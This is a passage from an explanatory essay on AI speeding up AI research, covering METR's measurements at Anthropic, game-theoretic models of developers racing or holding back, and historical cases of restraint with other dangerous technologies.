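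METR then surveyed 349 technical staff between February and April 2026. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The original trial, in which AI slowed people down, was under way in March 2025. The survey respondents were different people and were estimating value instead of speed, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about their estimates. METR (2026) noted that its own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. When METR looked at what some respondents had published, the highest estimates seemed exaggerated.

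### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on compute, headcount and test results. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published, and told METR it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

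METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

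The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of the released models alone would fit a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But new methods can also cause an acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code at that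 time. METR's baseline starts just before that earlier acceleration, so the recent one comes on top of it. Still, the index alone is not enough to tell whether an acceleration came from faster research or a good new idea.

Progress has also been uneven. In another analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all dominated by programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It found none on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but that measure had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. METR's estimate is similarly limited to well-specified tasks.

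According to Globaia, METR found that the faster pace came mainly from AI helping researchers. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

Conclusions from the assessment also depend heavily on who reads the data. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but admitted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from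 the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Measuring progress, and the distance to acceleration

A developer could check whether AI agents are speeding up progress or only increasing output by tracking how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls, using tests it has not trained its models to pass. If agents only produce more code and experiments, this rate will stay the same. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such figures. They would also require companies to report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

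Showing that AI caused the improvement also requires an experiment. Few researchers would now agree to work without AI, but a company could randomly assign some teams its newest model and others the previous one. It could give every team equal compute and compare how much each improves a model. This would measure how much one generation of AI helps improve the next, which the feedback loop depends on.

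Even a confirmed doubling of the pace of progress would not show whether the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter test, in which AI must keep accelerating progress after a company stops adding staff and training compute. No frontier developer has been in that position, because they are all still adding staff and compute.

The growth model gives a rough estimate of how far away this is. With staff and chips fixed, AI has to add research labour fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In Ho and Whitfill's data, OpenAI's software became about three times as efficient each year. To keep up that pace, AI would have to triple the effective amount of research labour every year if r is 1, or about double it if r is 1.5, and progress would accelerate only if research labour grew faster than that.

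AI sped up research at Anthropic about 1.7-fold in roughly a year, according to the AI Futures Project's conversion of METR's result. If doubling the labour makes research 1.5 times as fast, as in the earlier worked example, this speedup is equivalent to having about 2.5 times the labour. That increase is too small for acceleration if r is 1 but large enough if r is 1.5, and the available estimates of r cover both values.

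The estimate could be too high or too low. METR's index includes progress that came from more training compute, so software alone may have sped up by more than 1.7-fold. But some of the added labour came from running more agents on more chips, and in a software-driven explosion there would be no new chips to run them on.

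## A game-theoretic model of developers racing

A developer whose AI speeds up research can spend the time it gains on safety or on getting further ahead of its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper, gives the most exact form of the claim that competition pushes developers towards getting further ahead. It describes teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by skimping on precautions. A journal published the paper in 2016, and researchers have developed several later models that build on it or dispute it.

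### Teams, safety and enmity

The model has five parts:

- Capability (c). Each team has a random level of skill at building AI, between 0 and a maximum of µ (mu). If µ is large, skill mostly decides who wins. If µ is small, cutting corners does.
- Safety (s). Each team chooses a level between 0, no precautions at all, and 1, complete safety.
- Winning. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
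- Disaster. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Enmity (e). A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. At an e of 0 it does not mind who wins, and at an e of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its AI works in 90% of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to 0.536. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting.

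They stop at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. With n teams, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is that the team's AI now fails more often in the one case out of n that it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives:

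s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. In the example it gives 0.5. A team that moves to 0.4 lowers its payoff from 0.25 to 0.238, and one that moves to 0.6 lowers it to 0.243, so neither moves. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both chose complete safety.

### Why rivals and knowledge add to the danger

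Halving the enmity in this example reduces the chance of disaster to zero, because a team that gets half the benefit of its rival's success has less reason to take risks. The table gives that chance for other cases, all with µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
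| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. Knowledge about capabilities is dangerous for a different reason. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. With two teams and full enmity, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so even the strongest possible team accepts a 50% risk of disaster.

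When all teams have full information, the danger depends on the leader's lead, Δ (delta). Suppose the leader's safety level is s and the enmity between teams is e. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its safety to s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff, compared with s × (1 − e) if it loses. Overtaking is better for it only if s × e is larger than Δ, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e and still win. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader sets its safety at 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster.

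These effects have exceptions. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is slightly lower with five teams (4.0%) than with two (4.7%), because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

The percentages follow from payoffs that Armstrong and colleagues chose, not from data about any company. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that some team always builds the AI, so the teams cannot choose an outcome in which nobody does. Much of the later criticism of race models depends on teams having that option.

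### Newer models of competition

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models developers who each choose how loosely to restrict their technology. If any developer's restrictions are looser than some unknown threshold, the technology destroys everyone, so the developer with the loosest restrictions determines the risk for all. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and looser restrictions make them stronger competitors.

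A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival gives up strength without making anyone safer. So all of them end up equally loose, at a level determined by the one that values the prize most.

The outcome depends heavily on how much a small advantage matters, which Polborn represents by α (alpha). If α is 3, a developer 10% stronger than its only rival wins 57% of the time, and if α is 30, it wins 95% of the time. Suppose a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the risk rises in proportion to looseness. In the safest equilibrium, two rivals run a 7% risk of catastrophe with the lower α and a 42% risk with the higher one. At 42%, each expects a large loss, though both could have expected a small gain by staying within the safe range.

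With five rivals, the risks fall to 4.5% and 32%. In this model the risks are highest with two rivals, because a little extra strength is less likely to decide the contest when there are more rivals, while a rival's own destruction is just as bad for it however many others are destroyed too.

Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), comes to the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe.

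Whether fewer developers would be safer therefore depends on how a new developer affects the race. In the 2025 model, a newcomer makes recklessness less likely to benefit a developer, while in the 2026 model, it spreads a fixed pool of resources across more developers. Frontier developers compete for the same scarce chips and researchers, which supports the 2026 model, but their total spending has been growing fast, which counts against its assumption of a fixed pool.

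The model in the 2026 study also has a critical number of firms, above which they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, so limits on chips could backfire in a concentrated market.

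One result favours restraint. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This would also give firms a selfish reason to want common rules. By September 2026, some developers were asking for the race to be slowed, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### When holding back is the better reply

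In a simpler game, two developers each decide whether to build a dangerous AI at all. People who think a race is inevitable usually describe this game as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, argues that the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the players think disaster is unlikely enough.

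In the post's model, each developer gets 0 if neither builds, 1 for winning with a safe AI, and −1 for losing to a rival with a safe AI. If both build, each is equally likely to be first, and whoever is first may lose control of the AI. Suppose the chance of losing control is 5% and the payoff from that disaster is −9. The expected payoffs are then as follows, with developer A's listed first.

| Disaster risk 5% | B holds back | B builds |
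|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| A builds | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

If B holds back, A gets 0.50 by building and nothing by holding back. If B builds, A loses 0.45 by building and 1.40 by holding back. A does better by building in either case, and so does B, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and lose 0.45.

If the risk is 20% instead, the same assumptions give different payoffs.

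| Disaster risk 20% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| A builds | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

If B builds, A still does better by building. But if B holds back, A now loses 1.0 by building, because the possible disaster would also hit A. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable outcomes. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit each if they don't trust one another.

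The switch comes when the risk of disaster passes 1/(1 + d), where d is the harm of disaster divided by the benefit of winning. This threshold is 10% if d is 9, 1% if d is 99, and 50% if disaster is only as bad as winning is good. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments whom the post answers, thinks the risk must be roughly 50% for deterrence to work.

How bad it is to lose to a rival doesn't change this threshold, but it does change how confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back. At a risk of 20%, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that figure rises to 62%. With the original payoffs and a risk of 12%, just above the threshold, it is 81%. So even in a stag hunt, two developers who would both rather stop can end up racing because they don't trust each other enough.

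### What makes companies more likely to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, work through the same comparison for companies. All three were at OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that the industry could solve the problem itself. They list five things that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly:

- It trusts its rivals more to do the same.
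- It gains more when everyone is careful.
- It loses less if it is careful and a rival is not.
- It gains less by exploiting a careful rival.
- It loses more if nobody is careful.

Laws and markets can change most of these factors. Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for safety failures. These pressures are weaker for AI companies because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm falls on other people, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds what it is worth.

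Askell and colleagues also warn that modeling competition as a game played only once makes cooperation look harder than it is. Real companies compete repeatedly, so a company that cheats can expect its rivals to stop cooperating. Suppose a company gains 3 units this year by skipping safety tests, but loses 1 unit in every later year because its rivals then skip theirs. If the competition is likely to last more than three more years, the company can expect to lose more than it gains.

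An intelligence explosion would weaken this argument. If a one-year lead decides the race, the developer that cheats keeps its gain of 3 and never faces retaliation. Askell and colleagues acknowledge in a note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once.

### The case for restraint between states

The same disagreement exists about governments. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, assumes that exactly one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. It finds that countries will tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If the risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, similarly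 finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing is undermined by its own assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this. If so, a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyber weapons or limited strikes on data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

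Katzke and Futerman point to two further dangers. An AI able to overwhelm every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the sudden jump in ability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the AI stayed under control, it would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home. A government that takes all this into account should prefer mutual restraint to a race, which makes the situation a stag hunt, or what they call a "trust dilemma".

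The paper acknowledges that a rational government might still race. In its example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it builds. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building was below 10%, so the argument for cooperation depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

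Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control must be before a state prefers to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that the winner takes everything. For two equally capable states and a low level of technological uncertainty, they have three results:

- Both race if losing control costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win.
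- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Unequal states can behave differently. If the leader would win an even contest 88% of the time, and a loss of control is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

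These thresholds are probably too low for a real halt. In the model, a state that "pauses" keeps developing AI with perfect safety and still has an 18% chance of beating an equal rival that races. A government that actually stopped would have no chance of winning, so it would need a stronger reason to stop. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

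### Race talk that can cause a race

In a stag hunt, what each side believes about the other matters as much as the payoffs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that Americans have the wrong belief about China. He contends that Chinese AI strategy puts long-term economic development first, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. His 2026 chapter calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage "the most dangerous fiction", partly because it could become self-fulfilling.

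In the payoff table for a 20% risk, American leaders who think China is only 30% likely to hold back do best to build, even if China had intended to hold back. China's best reply is then to start its own project, as the Americans had feared.

Companies have other reasons to promote the story. According to The Wire China, they have cited the race when asking for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces the same message through newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings. The message has reached the government, and Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling the military that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

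This argument weakens the claim that American companies must race because China does. It gives much less support to the idea that those companies could stop, because Ó hÉigeartaigh himself describes them as racing one another.

### What the pessimists answer

Pessimists can accept the stag hunt model and still expect a race, because the players disagree about the risk. Suppose A thinks the chance of disaster is 20% and B thinks it is 5%. B will build regardless of what A does. A knows this and builds too, since it estimates that it would lose 1.8 by building and 2.6 by standing aside. One optimist is enough to start the race, much as the most eager developer determines the risk for everyone in Polborn's model.

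This conclusion also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If the loser's AI has its own independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk rises to 36% when both build. A then loses about 3.2 by building and 2.6 by holding back, so it should hold back even though B does not. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this point in a reply to a reader. Holding back helps A more than the world, because B still builds.

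Pessimists also doubt that anyone could detect cheating. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks "breakout" from a treaty would be too easy and too tempting. Ash argues that a country could build a superintelligence in secret and switch it on, and that its rival could not build one in time to retaliate.

Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which inspectors could tell apart from ordinary civilian ones. They concede that this would be harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the scale of training. A software-driven intelligence explosion would bring such algorithms, so inspectors would find restraint hardest to verify in the scenario where it matters most.

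Inspections can also cause problems by revealing how capable a developer is. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms treaties are rare because inspections reveal too much about a state's forces. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about who is ahead can make the leader more reckless. Ideally, an inspector would confirm that a developer is keeping its promise without revealing how capable its models are.

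Finally, pessimists point to the size of the prize. Aschenbrenner argues that a country a few months behind could fall behind permanently. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that under standard investment theory, states should wait when the outcome is so uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating. Tan explains this with a preemption model, in which each side moves early because it fears the other will move first.

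Faster progress raises the value of winning, but Katzke and Futerman point out that it also makes control harder. If the prize in the payoff table triples and disaster stays equally bad, the risk of disaster at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt rises from 10% to 25%. Developers who put the risk at 20%, and would have held back together, would then race unless the faster progress also convinced them that the risk had passed 25%.

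## Technologies that were held back, and whether AI resembles them

Game theory can't settle whether developers will race or hold back, because that depends on what they believe about the danger and about one another. How people treated earlier dangerous technologies gives some evidence about which they will do. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) disputes the assumption, common among pessimists, that people always build a technology if it is valuable enough.

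Grace lists technologies that people seem to have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and a great deal of medical research. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Grace describes the list as guesses, and infers from it that economic forces are weaker than most people think. She also includes penicillin, which nobody made a serious effort to turn into a drug until 1939, although Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. That delay was caused by neglect, so it is less relevant to AI, which is not being neglected.

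### How the cases were chosen

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then study the promising ones. Because they look specifically for restraint, the cases show that it is possible but not how often it happens. The search is also biased toward missing cases, since technologies that nobody built leave few traces.

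AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for the three cases the project has investigated:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists and environmental groups have blocked even the experiments that would have to come first.
- Some countries have given up nuclear power worth $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.
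- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have brought Covid vaccines forward. The delay cost $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

Most of the value of selling a vaccine two months earlier would have gone to the public, and the drug company might have earned little extra. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create.

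### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague at another institution objected that the bacteria might spread cancer, and Mertz dropped the experiment. Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, cloned animal genes in bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how Cohen and Boyer secured the patents, while Mertz's contribution went largely unrecognised.

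Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and the other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that the work could go on under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in 1976.

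Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium. Afterwards, the NIH could enforce the rules simply by withholding money, because it paid for most of the research. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that private companies followed the rules voluntarily.

Competition to develop a product put the rules under strain. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, a researcher at his university, the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread.

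The danger from recombinant DNA turned out to be minimal. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Restraint therefore required little sacrifice, and the NIH could relax its rules as the evidence came in. Berg doubted that the approach would work as well for later disputes, in which people had money at stake and had already taken sides.

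### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. When the gene-editing tool CRISPR made this practical, scientists called for a voluntary ban. According to *Trust in Science*, some veterans of Asilomar joined the call and cited Asilomar as their model.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to protect them from HIV. The voluntary ban had no inspectors, and most of the world learned of the experiment after the birth. The organisers of an international summit that month called the risks too great for clinical trials, but said it was time to define a path towards them. Leading scientists then called in *Nature* for a moratorium, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. A Chinese court later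 sent He Jiankui to prison for three years. China tightened its laws, and its 2024 guidelines prohibit implanting edited embryos, according to *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing*.

The births of genetically modified babies did not set off a race. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification even without a formal agreement. But they have given up little by holding back so far, because most couples who carry an inherited disease can have a healthy child by screening embryos instead.

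Commercial pressure is growing. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, is testing its gene-editing technology on cells and hopes to show that the benefits for embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). National rules can also change quickly. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* recounts that South Africa issued guidelines in 2024 that opened a route to heritable editing, then repealed them in 2025 after criticism.

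### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, but all known organisms use the same form of each to build their proteins and DNA. A "mirror" bacterium, made from the opposite forms, might escape the immune systems, viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create such bacteria and funders not to pay for the attempt. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells, and one, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up that research.

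The scientists' call against making mirror bacteria is the closest match to what AI pessimists want, since they acted before anything had gone wrong and against a danger that might be irreversible. It is also an easy case, because the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, no company depended on them, and work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, could continue. The call did not set up any inspections, and in the two years since, nobody has yet had to abandon a nearly finished product.

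### Intermediate-range missiles

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to give up weapons they had already built. The treaty covered all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, about two thirds of them Soviet. Both sides kept thousands of nuclear weapons on submarines, aircraft and longer-range missiles, so neither had to give up its deterrent.

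Inspectors counted missiles at bases, watched their destruction and made visits at short notice. The United States and the Soviet Union also each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so American inspectors scanned missiles as they left. The scans let them check whether a missile was the banned type without learning everything about its design.

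The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The United States also objected that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles. The treaty lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in August 2019.

### Two cases that favour the pessimists

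The United States began the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July.

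The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, and few of the scientists had seen the intelligence about Germany. But the case suggests that a project with enough money, staff and momentum can outlast the rivalry that started it. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not racing to build artificial general intelligence, American companies may not slow down when they learn this.

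In the other case, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but broke it by expanding its secret programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

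The convention had no way to verify compliance, partly because weapons laboratories are hard to tell from ordinary ones. Imperiale and Casadevall still count it as a success, since there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the past 50 years. A similar agreement on AI would achieve less if building an AI system is itself dangerous, because a country that cheats could lose control of its AI even if it never intended to use it as a weapon.

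### How AI compares

| Technology | Value to those holding back | Who had to hold back | Hiding a breach | Visible harm at the time | Agreement on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientific credit, with profits still distant | A small research community | Easy, but most work needed public money | None | Divided, though leading scientists backed a pause |
| Edited embryos | Small so far | Many laboratories and clinics | Easy until the birth | None before 2018, then a scandal | Broad |
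| Mirror bacteria | Small | A few laboratories | Fairly easy | None | Broad among the specialists involved |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Military | Two states | Hard while inspections lasted | None from these missiles | Strong |
| Frontier AI | Very large | Several companies in at least two countries | Hard for large data centres, easy for algorithms | Limited | Divided |

The clearest difference between AI and the technologies that were held back is commercial value. The moratorium on recombinant DNA came two years before Genentech existed, while frontier AI developers already have large revenues. AI also has a large community of researchers who have built careers on it. A taboo among scientists kept geoengineering research small for decades, but after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. A norm that depends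 so much on a few respected people would do little to restrain companies with billions of dollars at stake.

AI Impacts found that limits on using a technology often slow its development too. Nuclear power stopped getting cheaper partly because countries built fewer plants and so learned less from building them. AI developers can learn a lot by using their models internally, so limits on public release would slow them less.

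Visible accidents have helped create and preserve restraint. Opponents of nuclear power and of challenge trials still cite disasters and scandals from years or decades ago. But the public's reaction is hard to steer. AI Impacts observes that many people took the Chernobyl disaster as a reason to abolish nuclear power, when it could have been an argument for safer reactors. A fast intelligence explosion inside a company might leave little time between the first visible accident and a much larger one.

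AI is an intermediate case in how far researchers agree about the danger. Most of the researchers Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed saw automating AI research as a severe risk, but they disagreed about the timing. Scientists also disagreed about the danger of recombinant DNA in 1974 and still observed the moratorium, but they gave up much less than AI developers would, and for a much shorter time.

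The most important difference may be how often restraint has to succeed. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a country that prevents most unsafe plants avoids most of the harm. If a single AI system can endanger everyone, stopping nine reckless projects out of ten may not be enough. The births of gene-edited babies in 2018 did no damage beyond the families involved, but a single AI developer that refuses to hold back could do far more.

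### The case for building brakes

In March 2026 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such restraint would bind, but wrote in a personal capacity. Carlsmith argues that each generation of AI takes time to make safe, and that in some realistic scenarios developers racing each other will not have enough time. He argues that anyone who accepts this but rules out restraint is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He therefore wants governments and companies to "build the brakes", creating the ability to slow down or stop before they know whether they will need it.

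Delay has a downside even if everyone complies. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Nick Bostrom, who counts only people alive today and assumes a death rate of 2.5%, would accept a few years of delay at most.

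A company with a lead can slow down without falling behind, but only for as long as the lead lasts. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation, under which an agency approves each step without building any AI itself, much as aviation authorities certify planes. Between rival states he sees two main obstacles:

- Algorithms are hard to monitor. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the leader pauses, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this research, but automation could speed it up. He compares the problem to the Soviet biological weapons programme.
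- Inspectors who judge whether a new model is safe may need to see how it works. The leading country would expect its secrets to reach its rivals, including any hidden projects they had.

Chips are easier to control because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years if it limited compute and tightened the limits as algorithms improved, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

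Carlsmith concedes that restraining AI development could also do harm. He worries most about concentrated power, especially if countries merge their projects into one or a single state enforces the rules through military dominance. Monitoring algorithmic research closely enough to rule out secret projects could also require frightening levels of surveillance. Democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states, either by regulating themselves more strictly or by giving their rivals time and technical secrets. He thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

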